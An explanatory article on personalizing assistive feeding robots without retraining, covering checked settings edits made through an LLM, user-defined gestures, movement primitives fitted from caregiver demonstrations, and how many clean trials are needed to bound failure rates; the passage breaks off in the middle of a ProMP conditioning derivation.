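# Personalizing assistive robots without retraining: settings, memory and choice of skills

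## What stays fixed, what may change, and why

An assistive robot does physical tasks for people who cannot do them alone, such as bringing food to the mouth, fetching a cup or opening a drawer. It typically has a motorized arm on a wheelchair, a stand or a wheeled base. Personalization means making the robot suit one person and one home, which engineers can do in two broad ways. They can retrain the robot's software on data from that person, or they can leave the tested software alone and change only limited things around it, such as the robot's speed or its record of where the cups are.

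*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot and CR2, a user who helped to design it. CR2 has a spinal cord injury in the neck and can barely move the head. Many users can lean forward to take a bite from a fork that stops short of the face, but the robot has to place the food inside CR2's mouth. CR2 controls an iPad through a tracker that follows a reflective dot on the nose. Opening the mouth is a poor signal for the next bite when CR2 eats in company, because people also open their mouths to talk. So CR2 added a custom signal, which is to hold the mouth open for longer.

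A laboratory test would probably miss most of this. Amal Nanavati, who led a separate feeding project, explains in the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that to study one component, researchers have to control everything else about the meal. But in the homes where Jenamani and colleagues tested their robot, changes in the light sometimes kept it from finding the food on the plate, and the researchers had to enter details such as table height for each new scene.

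Someone with little arm movement may also be unable to push the robot away. CR2 had an emergency-stop button, but not every design gives the user one. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a home study with people paralysed in all four limbs, the robot's built-in stop button was on its head and was meant for a researcher or caregiver to press. A steering error once caused the arm to touch a user's torso. Nobody was injured, but the incident shows why evidence gathered before the robot moves matters so much to these users.

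### The parts and their names

The *base policy* is the tested program that turns camera images and instructions into robot motion. It may be a library of *skills*, which are self-contained behaviours, such as skewering food or opening a drawer, that other software can call by name. It may also be a *neural network*, a program whose response to its inputs depends on a very large set of numbers, called *network weights*, that training sets. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a neural network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. A *large language model*, or LLM, reads and writes text; in assistive robots it mostly turns a user's words into settings, rules or plans.

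*Retraining* means changing the network weights after deployment, usually by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small new dataset. A *frozen* network is one whose weights don't change. *Validation* means gathering evidence that a robot behaves acceptably over a stated range of situations and settings.

Roboticists commonly write a policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of an action a given an observation o and a language instruction l. *AutoEval* (2025) uses this notation and treats evaluation as estimating the probability that the policy completes a task. Personalization needs two more symbols:

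π_θ(action | observation, instruction, c)

Here θ stands for the weights and, if the base policy is a library of skills, the fixed code of those skills. The letter c stands for any personal information the robot consults, such as settings, memory and notes. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) similarly describes a personalized policy as one that depends on information about the user as well as the state of the world, and calls retraining on new data the traditional way to get one.

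An engineer can keep the weights θ and change c within the permitted set C, or replace θ with new weights θ′. In *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) count an update to any neural component of the deployed robot as a change of weights, even if the rest stays frozen. By that rule, training a small add-on network on CR2's meals produces a θ′. A running tally of which skill worked on which food belongs to c, because it changes no network.

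### The argument for leaving the weights alone

The case for keeping θ has three steps, and each needs a premise that can fail.

Tests made with weights θ still count as long as the personal settings c stay within the range tested. A failure rate applies to a combination of weights, settings and situations, so reusing it assumes that the tests covered C and that the home resembles the test situations. The second assumption is shakier. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that success rates reflect only the tested conditions. They cite a benchmark in which a different camera position cut one VLA's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8% with no change to its weights. Freezing θ prevents surprises caused by new weights, but not those caused by new situations.

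Software can check a proposed c before the robot moves. On CR2's robot, the speed for picking up a bite can be low, medium or high, and the system rejects any other value. This works if a program can tell from c alone whether it belongs to C, and if everything in C leads to acceptable motion. The first condition is easy to meet for a number or a name from a list, but much harder for a free sentence or a recorded movement. A program can check the format of these, but the format reveals little about the motion that will follow. The check also can't catch a misunderstanding if the resulting values are permitted. This happened when CR1, the other user in the home study, asked for a button press to end each sip, and the LLM applied the button to the fork and the mouth wiper as well.

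Finally, people can often read c, correct it and undo it. CR1 found the mistake by asking the system how a transfer ends, and fixed it by restating the request more precisely. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) makes readability a design goal. Its method turns a reaction such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into a tree of yes-or-no questions that sets the robot's speed, distance and notifications. The paper also argues that VLAs lack the transparency that safety-critical clinical settings require. This assumes that c is separate from the network, in a form a person can follow, and that the robot's behaviour follows what is written there. When c is a recording of images and joint positions, it is easy to delete but almost unreadable. And where an LLM explains the settings, as on CR2's robot, the explanation can be wrong.

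A caregiver can delete one wrong line from a list of preferences and keep the rest. Engineers can also reverse a weight update by restoring a saved copy of the old weights, but that discards everything the update taught, good and bad. Keeping preferences outside the weights also helps with finding faults. Huang and colleagues point out that removing the supplied information and running the task again shows whether that information caused a change in behaviour. Restoring old weights gives a similar test, but only for the update as a whole.

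The robot can do only what θ and C already allow. If the library has no skill for peeling an orange, changing the speed setting will not add one. CR1 wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges and less on the chicken, but the robot had a single setting for dipping, so CR1 would have had to keep changing it between bites. The designers could expand C to include a setting for each food, but they would then have more to test, and a small C was meant to limit testing. The limit is less strict when c contains recorded demonstrations, because a frozen network may be able to follow a recording of a task it was not trained on.

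### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a manufacturer tests the robot with its weights fixed at θ, and it delivers 300 bites without the fork hitting the user's face. How low is the failure rate?

If each bite fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n bites in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 bites without a failure, the bound is just under 1%. For the smaller tests common in robotics, Gao and colleagues calculate the same bound as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

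The same rule applies to side effects in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that seeing no harmful events does not prove there is no risk, and that reviewers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. For a robot, this means deciding beforehand what counts as a failure and having sensors or observers that would detect one.

A failure rate "below 1%" could also still mean frequent failures. In the five meals of solid food that CR1 and CR2 ate, the robot made about 15 attempts per meal to bring a bite to the mouth. At three such meals a day, a 1% failure rate would mean a failure roughly every two days. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 bites without a failure, or about 2,000 meals.

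The trials also have to be independent. Gao and colleagues note that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Three hundred bites of the same dish in one kitchen are much better evidence of how the robot will perform in that kitchen than of how it will perform in CR2's.

The bound also depends on which c the testers used. Three speeds and a confirmation prompt that is either on or off make six combinations. If the manufacturer spreads 300 bites evenly over them, each combination gets 50, and the bound for any one of them is 5.8%. CR2 may well keep one combination for months, so the 5.8% bound is the one that matters to CR2. To support "below 1%" for each combination separately, the manufacturer needs 1,800 clean bites. That is a lot of testing, but the manufacturer does it only once, because every customer shares the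 same θ and the same C.

Suppose the manufacturer now fine-tunes the network on CR2's own meals. The 300 bites were a sample of θ's behaviour. The new network θ′ may be better, but it has no trials of its own yet, so the formula gives no bound for it. It is not safe to assume that a small update changes behaviour only a little and that most of the old evidence still applies, though this is sometimes true.

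In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA in simulation to put a bowl on a stove. In two separate training runs, it succeeded in 43 and 39 of 50 trials. They then taught it to put the bowl on a cabinet, mixing in a few examples from the stove task. When given the stove instruction again, it moved the bowl to the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 trials. The network's responses to the images saved for replay stayed fairly stable, but its responses to other images from the same recordings shifted 22 times as much in one run and 68 times as much in the other. The problem could therefore easily have gone unnoticed in a quick check of the saved images.

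*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test on a real robot arm. Fine-tuning brought a VLA's accuracy on its training data to 100%, but the training curves looked much the same when the images were plain black. The fine-tuned network also gave markedly different outputs from the original on examples that the researchers had already validated. They trained without a validation loop, so the result is stronger evidence against trusting training scores than against fine-tuning. There are remedies for this kind of forgetting, including one proposed by Chen and colleagues, but anyone who uses one still has to validate θ′ before releasing it. If a thousand customers each had their own network, the same 1% bound would take 300,000 clean bites, and more after every update.

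Keeping θ fixed gives no protection if c leaves the tested range. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) gave a frozen VLA named π0.5 (unrelated to the formula above) two wordings of the same request in simulation. It succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui changed the instruction rather than c, but a preference note or memory entry may also reach a network as words, and I see no reason to expect the network to be less sensitive to wording there. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing to a person, so a designer cannot rely on common sense to judge which untested inputs are close to the tested ones.

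Their remedy also left the weights unchanged. A second model rewrote each instruction once, before the robot moved, following rules about which phrasings the network handles well. On twelve tasks not used to make the rules, this raised the success rate of a related frozen VLA by 16 to 27% in relative terms.

### Kinds of change

Designs that keep θ differ in what they put into c and around the policy. They run roughly from the tightest limits to the loosest:

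- A user asks aloud for a change, and an LLM turns the request into new values for settings, each with a fixed range.
- A caregiver's feeding motion becomes a movement primitive, a compact formula whose goal, timing or shape a few numbers can change.
- The robot learns from its results which of a few existing fork motions to use on which food.
- Preference notes, written statements of what the user wants, guide the robot when it plans.
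- An object memory records which things are in the home, where they are and what state they are in.
- A frozen network draws on stored demonstrations, recordings of successful performances, and in *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) adding recordings to the store is how the robot takes on new tasks.
- A frozen policy works inside a larger system that adds memory, skills for recovering from mistakes and an action filter, a separate program that blocks motions that break a rule such as a minimum distance.

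## A feeding robot whose settings are changed by spoken request

The strictest way to limit personalization is to let users change only the settings that engineers have chosen in advance, so that everything else stays as the engineers tested it. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot from the University of Washington that works largely this way. Jonathan Ko, who helped design it, used it at home for ten meals over five days. Ko has a spinal cord injury high in the neck and controls his laptop and phone with a joystick in his mouth.

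### A settings menu in one home

The Washington robot is an arm with six joints that holds a fork. The user picks a piece of food on a camera picture. The arm skewers it, pauses in a resting position and moves to a "staging" position, from which the camera can find the user's face. Then it carries the fork in a straight line towards the mouth. The menu lets the user change:

- the three arm positions that link these motions (above the plate, resting and staging)
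- how far from the mouth the fork stops, and how fast it moves near the face
- whether the robot waits for a tap at certain stages or continues by itself, for instance once the camera finds a face
- which of two ready-made obstacle maps the motion planner uses, one for a user in a wheelchair and one for a user in bed

The arm positions are much less restricted than the other settings. Ko could steer the arm joint by joint into almost any pose and save it, so nobody could have tested every pose in advance. Whatever pose the user saves, the planner rejects paths with large joint swings, and the arm stops approaching the face if the fork meets a force above 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. The settings screen also lets the user try the motions to and from a new pose immediately, and shows whether face detection works from there.

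Ko needed adjustable settings because he alternates between days in bed and days in a wheelchair, and the plate, the tilt of the bed and the light all varied between meals. He started every meal by checking his saved positions, and he adjusted the resting position until the arm stayed well clear of his computer. Once, when reflections from his forehead confused the face detector, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head. In some light he did not trust the robot near his eyes, so he steered the fork to his mouth himself. That normally takes many commands, but he found a resting position from which he only had to turn one joint, a use of the setting that Nanavati and colleagues had not foreseen.

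In six of the ten meals, the robot brought at least 80% of bites to the mouth by itself, and in five it picked up at least 80% by itself. Ko steered it for the rest. The researchers concluded that homes vary so much that users must be able to adjust the robot and see what each adjustment does. They also concluded that users need several levels of control because things will go wrong, and that the robot is worth using at some meals and not at others. Ko liked it for dinner in front of the television. CREATE, a centre at the university that helped to pay for the trial, reports that a customized "rest mode" made the robot better for snacking while he worked, but Ko himself said he could not eat and work at once because he had to watch the robot.

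Five other people ate a meal with the robot on campus, but the researchers offered them hardly any of the settings, so the evidence for the menu comes almost entirely from Ko, one of its designers. The menu had limits even for him, because the fork kept arriving at his eye level and no setting fixed that. He also did not want to control everything. When the researchers discussed letting him edit the obstacle map, he said, "Totally automate that. Just the thought of it makes my head hurt."

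### From a sentence to a checked edit

FEAST, the Cornell robot that CR1 and CR2 used, lets people say what they want, so they don't have to know which setting to look for in a menu.

Each FEAST skill is a *behaviour tree*, a readable diagram of steps and conditions that decides which action the robot performs next. Jenamani and colleagues gave the steps named parameters, and gave each parameter a *parameter domain*, the set of values it may take. The tree for picking up a bite has three:

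- Speed: low, medium or high
- TimeToWaitBeforeAutocontinue: 5 to 100 seconds
- AskUserForConfirmation: true or false

Suppose a user says, "Give me more time before you pick up the next bite."

1. An LLM (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024) receives the request, a short explanation of the situation, the behaviour trees and the format its answer must have. It returns a structured edit, such as "in AcquireBite, set TimeToWaitBeforeAutocontinue to 60".
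2. Ordinary code checks the format and checks that the named steps and parameters exist. If they don't, the LLM gets the error message and tries again, up to three times.
3. More code checks the content. A new value must lie in the parameter's domain. An edit may also add a step to a tree, but only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retraction of the arm. The arm may retract only from positions that the researchers have tested.
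4. The system applies the edits that pass, and the LLM writes the user a short summary of what changed and what failed.

One request can produce several edits, some of which may fail. At the first dinner CR1 said, "Feed me as fast as you can." The robot replied that it would now handle drinks and wipes faster, but that the change had not worked for the fork. CR1 asked how to speed up the fork, learned what the setting was called, and asked again using that name. Over the six home meals the two users made 29 requests for changes. In eight cases the robot replied that at least part of the change had failed.

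The main strength of the design is that the check in step 3 uses no LLM. If GPT-4o misreads a sentence, the worst result is a permitted setting that the user didn't want, not a new arm motion or a fourth speed. A conventional planner, not the LLM, works out the order of the skills, so a robot holding the fork puts it back before reaching for the mug.

The guarantee holds only if people choose the domains well, though. Jenamani and colleagues write that they chose them carefully enough to guarantee safety. At the same first dinner, CR1 asked the robot to bring everything as close to the mouth as possible, and the system set the distance to 7 cm, the limit. CR1 needed the fork closer, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6 cm during the meal. The change may have been safe, but tests with a 7 cm minimum don't show whether 6 cm is safe, and the software had no way to reject the new limit.

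### Gestures are looser

FEAST also lets users invent gestures. CR2, for example, held their mouth open for a long time as a signal when other people were present. To add a gesture, the LLM writes a program instead of choosing a value for a setting.

The user names and describes the gesture, then records three to five examples each of the gesture and of other movements. GPT-4o writes a short Python program that uses the positions of the head and of points on the face to detect the gesture. The program may include adjustable numbers, such as how far the head must turn. The software tries ten values for each and keeps those that best distinguish the gesture from the other movements in the recordings. If the program crashes or gets a recording wrong, GPT-4o can try up to three more times. If it still hasn't succeeded, the system keeps the best version, even though it may make mistakes.

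Both gestures that CR2 created at the recorded meals seem to have ended that way. One was an open mouth, and the other was holding the head still for five seconds to end a mouth wipe. The system gave each an accuracy of 83.33%, which must mean five right out of six, since there were six to ten recordings in total. Six recordings are very weak evidence of how often a detector will go off by accident during an hour's conversation.

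Jenamani and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which three people without disabilities imitated eight gestures while strapped into a wheelchair. Personalized detectors scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed gestures and false alarms, compared with 0.63 for detectors without personalized numbers. The scores appear to come from the same recordings the software used for tuning, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

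Code cannot check such a program against a list of permitted programs, because no such list exists. The program's place in the tree limits the damage, since it only supplies a yes or no at a step where the robot is already waiting. A faulty detector can start an approved motion at the wrong moment or fail to start it, but it cannot alter the motion. The wrong moment could still be unpleasant or worse for CR2, who takes food from a fork inside the mouth. FEAST therefore lets users test a new gesture with the gripper empty and near the face.

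### Counting the settings

Suppose the waiting time can take only whole seconds. That leaves 96 possible waits, and the three settings for picking up a bite allow

3 × 96 × 2 = 576 combinations.

It takes 300 clean bites to support a claim of "below 1%", so supporting it separately for each combination of settings would take 172,800 clean bites, or about 11,500 meals at 15 bites a meal.

Each additional skill multiplies the count. Two skills with these same three settings have 576² = 331,776 combinations, and three have 576³, about 191 million. These are not FEAST's real totals, because its skills do not all have the same settings. Handling the fork alone involves four actions, each with its own speed setting (picking the fork up, getting food, bringing it to the mouth and putting the fork away), which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations of speeds. Adding pauses and retractions increases the number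 further.

Testing all 191 million combinations is impractical, so a sensible tester changes one setting at a time and leaves the others at their defaults. For a single skill, this covers 99 of the 576 combinations. That is enough if the settings don't affect one another, and many don't. For example, waiting 42 seconds instead of 41 doesn't change how the fork enters a potato.

Speed and distance are another matter. Suppose an emergency stop cuts in just as the fork reaches its intended stopping point in front of the face. If the fork is moving at speed v and brakes at a rate a, it travels a further v²/(2a). Take some made-up figures, with a braking rate of 0.25 metres per second squared, a default speed of 0.1 metres per second and a default gap of 15 cm:

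| Speed | Gap to the face | Extra travel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 15 cm | 2 cm | clear |
| 0.2 m/s | 15 cm | 8 cm | clear |
| 0.1 m/s | 7 cm | 2 cm | clear |
| 0.2 m/s | 7 cm | 8 cm | contact |

Each new value passes when tested alone, but the two fail together. At the first dinner, CR1 asked for both the highest speed and the smallest distance. The paper reports no injury, and FEAST's real speeds and braking may leave plenty of room, but testing the values one by one could not have shown that the combination was safe.

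The checks that Jenamani and colleagues describe compare each setting's value only with that setting's domain, so C contains every combination of values from those domains. Designers could exclude dangerous combinations with a rule that links settings, such as "no high speed within 10 cm of the face". Code can check such a rule as easily as it checks a single value, but it is hard to know which settings interact.

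### Protection that does not depend on the settings

FEAST has a second set of safeguards that work the same way whatever the user has chosen. If the software detects a face or plate outside its expected zone, the robot switches to a safe state, which keeps it from offering food to a caregiver standing behind the user. The software also stops the arm if the forces in the joints differ from what the motion should produce. During transfers inside the mouth, the arm gives way when pushed. The fork holder has a weak point that snaps under too much force, leaving only the fork tip in the mouth. The user and the researcher have emergency-stop buttons, and a watchdog program stops the robot if a sensor or button fails.

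In *An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System*, Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier joint project of the Cornell and Washington groups that used the same kind of breakaway fork. They report that the fork had never needed to break during transfers inside the mouth.

Based on these six safeguards, Jenamani and colleagues argue that FEAST meets ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots. This is their own assessment, not a certificate, and many of its entries only refer to the arm manufacturer's user guide. It is least convincing on wrong decisions by the robot. There they claim that the system can correctly tell food from non-food, but elsewhere in the paper they report that the food detector often mislabels items and that changing light made food hard to find. The assessment also doesn't cover combinations of settings.

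### What 21 people asked for

Before the home trial, Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 people who need help with eating, including CR1 and CR2. The researchers showed them videos of the robot in various situations and asked what they would want changed. People often wanted opposite things. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it neared the head, while another, who has a breathing tube in the neck, has to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites when other people were present, while another felt that having to press a switch and then wait took control away. Several expected their needs to change as their condition changed.

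The researchers sorted the requests into 46 types and judged that FEAST covers 36 of them, the Washington robot 17, and FLAIR 15. FLAIR is an earlier system whose food-handling skills FEAST reuses.

The design of the comparison favours FEAST. The same team gathered the requests using videos of its own robot, built the robot to meet them and then marked all three systems. Many of the 36 types have little to do with spoken requests, such as detachable fork tips, a status light and the ability to serve a drink. The Washington robot should probably score 18. The table marks it as unable to detect when the user has finished taking a bite, but according to the explanation beside that mark, all three systems can, and Nanavati and colleagues describe an empty-fork detector that does this.

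The ten types that FEAST does not cover say more about the limits of settings than the score does. Five need new skills, sensors or equipment:

- wiping the mouth of someone who keeps still, instead of holding a cloth near it
- noticing food on the face
- keeping the meal warm
- picking up finger food
- control by eye gaze

No speed or waiting time setting will produce any of these. At the fifth meal, CR2 wanted the food warmed up, so a researcher microwaved it.

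Users also wanted to edit the arm's fixed positions and switch between saved set-ups for different places. The Washington menu already lets users do both, but on FEAST a researcher has to do them. Other requests were to assign meanings to different patterns of button presses and to have the robot learn users' preferences over time. CR1 suggested a modest version of this learning, in which the user describes the setting of the meal and the system proposes starting values.

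The tenth is movement that looks natural and comfortable in company. It is hard to say which parameter would control this, because the way an arm moves in front of guests can't be picked from a list of values. FEAST can stay silent, which both users asked for when they had company, and it can retract the arm after every bite, which only CR1 asked for. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), which reviews both the Cornell and the Washington robots, concludes that building a single system that supports both social dining and individual customization is still an open problem.

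### Six meals at home

CR1 and CR2 each ate three meals with FEAST at home in January 2025: one with nothing else going on, one in front of the television and one with company. Both are co-authors of the paper and had worked with the team since late 2022, so they knew the robot far better than a new user would.

Across the five meals that included food, the robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts (87%) and delivered it in 70 of 76 (92%). The sixth meal was only a protein shake. Jenamani and colleagues report 89% and 93% because they average the success rates for each meal. They cite earlier research suggesting that 80% is good enough for picking up food.

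Researchers stepped in 18 times. They classed eight of these interventions as web page problems, mostly because of a network fault, and seven as hardware problems, including four caused by a damaged marker on the mug. Two involved the robot's skills, including the change from 7 to 6 cm. No check on settings could have caught some of the faults. At CR2's lunch with company, the arm fell after delivering a drink, possibly because of low voltage. The researchers cut short another meal, which is not among the six, after a similar fall.

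The researchers classed only one intervention as a personalization problem. CR1, eating with a guest, asked the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing by itself. A bug kept the change from reaching one of the screens, so a researcher entered it by hand. Even then, CR1 kept watching the countdown while trying to follow the conversation, and planned to set it "much longer" next time, but the published range ends at 100 seconds. A three-minute wait poses no obvious danger, so the limit made the meal less comfortable for CR1 and probably didn't make it safer.

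Users also had trouble predicting what the robot was waiting for. They often forgot which settings they had chosen, and they asked the researchers 20 questions over the six meals. They could open the page for questioning the robot only between tasks. When the mouth wiper was in front of CR2's face, CR2 could not see the screen, so readable settings were of limited use then. CR2 suggested a small display on the gripper or a way to ask aloud what to do next.

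An occupational therapist who had not worked on FEAST then tested it in ten scenarios that the therapist had written, such as one with a user who cannot open their mouth wide. The therapist rated the personalization a success in every scenario and always preferred the personalized robot to the default. Across the ten scenarios, the therapist made 13 requests for changes and asked two questions. The check rejected a request to bring the wiper within 3 cm of the face. The test supports the claim that a newcomer can operate the system, but one therapist playing ten roles is weaker evidence than ten new users with their own disabilities would be.

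### Valid edits that nobody wanted

CR1 asked for a button press at the end of each sip, but the LLM changed the setting for the fork and the wiper as well as the mug. All three edits passed the domain check because each named a real parameter and gave it a permitted value. The check cannot catch this kind of error because it doesn't compare the edits with the user's request.

Correcting the error took four more requests and two questions. When CR1 asked for sensors to end each bite, the LLM switched all three tools to sensors. When CR1 asked for the button "only when taking a sip", it switched all three back to the button. CR1 finally got the right result by spelling out the setting for each tool. An error like this is a nuisance for users who can reach the button, but it may leave those who can't with a fork in front of their face.

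In the log of the third meal, CR2's request appears as "Top show continue confirmation pages on the web interface". The first word was almost certainly "Stop". The system made a valid edit that turned the confirmation pages on, although CR2 wanted them off.

The summaries are meant to expose such mistakes, and CR1's first summary did, because it listed drinks, utensils and wipes. But an LLM writes the summaries too, so they can be wrong. When the therapist asked the robot to start feeding without waiting for an open mouth, the LLM confused this with a request to remove a page from the screen. Twice the reply said that the robot would no longer wait for a signal or confirmation. Only a direct question revealed that the robot still needed the open mouth.

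A fairly simple partial fix would be for ordinary code to turn each edit into a fixed sentence, such as "Fork: transfer now ends with a button press", and show it to the user before applying the edit. The sentence would match the edit exactly, and CR1 could have rejected two of the three lines. However, this would add a confirmation for people who keep asking for fewer. A newer LLM would probably misread fewer requests than GPT-4o did, but any misreading that produced a permitted value would still be accepted.

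### One setting for two foods

The trouble with the ranch dressing had a different cause. The LLM could have understood CR1 perfectly and still failed, because no single dipping depth suits both foods. CR1 needed a rule that gives a depth for each food.

Shankar and colleagues use a format that would fit here, in which an LLM writes a default value followed by exceptions, as in "default: medium distance; if approaching the user's side, then high". For CR1 it might read "default: shallow dip; if potato, then deep". The robot dips one piece at a time, and the depth for potato has no obvious effect on the chicken. If that holds, the extra testing only has to cover 30 pairs of food and depth (three depths for each of ten foods), not all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sets of rules.

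Food recognition would become a new weak point, because a rule that starts with "if potato" works only when the robot can recognize a potato. Jenamani and colleagues report that their detector can confuse similar foods, such as chicken nuggets and potato wedges on the same plate. During the trial, it needed descriptions like "yellow potato wedge piece" to tell them apart. A mislabelled wedge still gets the same amount of sauce if all foods share one dipping depth, but the mistake would change what the robot does if each food had its own rule.

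At a dinner of chicken nuggets, apple slices and ketchup, CR2 asked the robot not to dip the apple in ketchup. The robot replied that it would now dip apples only lightly, which hid the lack of a separate setting for apples. With a single dipping depth for all foods, the change would also have made the chicken's dip shallower, just after CR2 had asked for more ketchup on it. CR2 later learned from a researcher that the apple was being dipped because CR2 had been selecting the ketchup by mistake on the manual control page.

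## A caregiver's feeding motion stored as an adjustable formula

Some movements are easier to show than to specify in settings. A caregiver may know that one person needs the spoon to come in low and from the left, but no menu includes that curve, and the caregiver could describe it only roughly in words. Instead, the caregiver can guide the robot's arm along the right path by hand. The robot stores the motion as a movement primitive, a formula with a few adjustable numbers. The base policy stays the same, but c now contains a curve, and the number of possible curves is unlimited.

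### Five demonstrations by hand

*Personalization Framework for Adaptive Robotic Feeding Assistance* (Canal, Alenyà and Torras, 2016) proposes that engineers give the robot generic skills at the factory, such as grasping a spoon and picking up food. At home, a caregiver then reshapes only the part of the motion that involves the person being fed: the approach, the wait while the person eats and the retreat. At mealtimes, a camera finds the person's face, and the robot adjusts the personalized motion to the person's position.

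The caregiver teaches the robot by guiding its arm through a whole bite while the motors cancel the arm's weight. The software records the path and uses the place where the caregiver stops as the feeding point. After several repetitions, it calculates the average path and how much the repetitions differed at each moment.

The Barcelona researchers first recorded demonstrations on a mannequin. In one set of five, the caregiver tried to repeat the same movement, and in another the caregiver varied the approach but ended at the same point. The average movements from the two sets looked much alike, but only the varied set showed which part of the movement needs precision, because its paths spread out on the way and drew together at the mouth. Canal and colleagues therefore recommend varying the demonstrations somewhat. They then recorded five demonstrations with yogurt on a spoon and five with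 a french fry on a fork, using a human test subject. Nobody had programmed a rule about spilling, but the spoon's tilt varied little on the way to the mouth, where tilting would spill the yogurt, and more on the way back. The fork's tilt was freer throughout.

They also tried letting the robot play its factory motion while the caregiver pushed it off course. The arm kept moving back towards its old path and the caregiver kept pulling it away, which left wobbles of about half a centimetre in the recording. Making the arm stiffer reduced the wobble but made the arm harder to push.

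These experiments show that a few demonstrations can capture where and how a caregiver feeds someone. They give little evidence of whether being fed this way is pleasant, because the paper reports no comfort ratings, spills or success rates. The method also depends on a helper, since CR2 can ask FEAST for a change but would need someone else to move this robot's arm.

### A spring with a learned push

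A more recent feeding robot, described in *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (Wong, Thamrongaphichartkul and colleagues, 2026), needs only one demonstration. The researchers recorded one person scooping food and offering it, with motion-capture markers on the spoon. Their software split the recording into scooping and feeding motions and fitted a *dynamic movement primitive*, or DMP, to each. Before the robot moves, a camera measures the position of the mouth, which becomes the goal of the feeding motion. The spoon's final tilt stays the same as in the demonstration.

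A DMP treats the spoon as if a spring were pulling it to the mouth, with enough friction to stop it from bouncing. A changing push bends its path into the demonstrated shape and then fades away. For a single coordinate, such as height, the equation that Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, published can be written as

τ²ÿ = k(g − y) − dτẏ + (g − y₀)f(s)

f(s) = s × [w₁ψ₁(s) + … + wₙψₙ(s)] / [ψ₁(s) + … + ψₙ(s)]

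- y is the spoon's height, ẏ its speed and ÿ its acceleration.
- y₀ is the starting height and g is the goal.
- τ sets the duration. Doubling it makes the motion take twice as long.
- k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and d is the friction. Setting d = 2√k makes the spring settle as fast as it can without bouncing.
- s is a clock that starts at 1 and decays towards 0, following τṡ = −αs, where α is a positive constant.
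- f is the learned push, before scaling by the distance g − y₀.
- ψ₁ to ψₙ are fixed bell-shaped curves, each of which is active during a different part of the motion.
- w₁ to wₙ are the *coefficients*, which hold the shape of the demonstration. They are not network weights, since the formula contains no neural network.

The software puts the recorded positions, speeds and accelerations into the equation, calculates the push that would have produced them, and finds the coefficients that best fit that push. To reuse the motion, it keeps the coefficients and changes g, y₀ or τ.

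If the spoon starts at rest, the solution always has the form

y(t) = y₀ + (g − y₀) × u(t/τ)

where u is a fixed curve that comes from the demonstration. This makes the effect of each change easy to predict. Halving the duration doubles every speed and quadruples every acceleration, which matters if there is soup on the spoon. Changing the goal stretches the whole curve in proportion.

Stretching can go badly wrong, though. Suppose a cup stands straight ahead of the spoon. In the demonstration the mouth is 2 cm to the right of the starting point, and the caregiver swings the spoon 10 cm to the right to get around the cup. The sideways part of the motion then behaves like this:

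| Mouth, relative to the start | Widest point of the swing |
|---|---|
| 2 cm to the right (as demonstrated) | 10 cm to the right |
| 6 cm to the right | 30 cm to the right |
| straight ahead | no swing, so the spoon hits the cup |
| 2 cm to the left | 10 cm to the left |

The formula aims the spoon correctly at the mouth in all four cases. Wong and colleagues use this version of the equation, with a separate scaling for each coordinate. The survey *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) describes later versions that remove the factor (g − y₀) from the push, and others that limit unnatural stretching. An engineer who picks a DMP for feeding therefore needs to know which version it is.

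Wong and colleagues show a real arm completing the sequence with a seated participant but give no success rate. Their experiment is evidence that the camera, the formula and the arm work together, but it does not yet show that the robot can feed someone reliably.

### A range of motions and a new mouth height

A DMP fitted to one demonstration contains no information about which parts of the motion matter. The Barcelona robot uses a *probabilistic movement primitive*, or ProMP, which Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, introduced to represent many ways of doing the same movement. Again for a single coordinate,

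y(t) = w₁φ₁(t) + … + wₙφₙ(t) + ε, where w follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ

The *basis functions* φ₁ to φₙ are fixed curves, each covering part of the movement, and ε is a small random error. The list of coefficients w = (w₁, …, wₙ) sets how much of each curve to add. Each demonstration has its own list. The mean μ is the average of these lists, and Σ is a table of how much each coefficient varies between demonstrations and which coefficients vary together. Running through the basis functions faster or slower changes the movement's duration.

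To move the feeding point, the software *conditions* the distribution, which means favouring the motions that pass close to a requested point:

K = Σφ / (φᵀΣφ + σ²)

μ_new = μ + K(y* − φᵀμ)

Σ_new = Σ − KφᵀΣ

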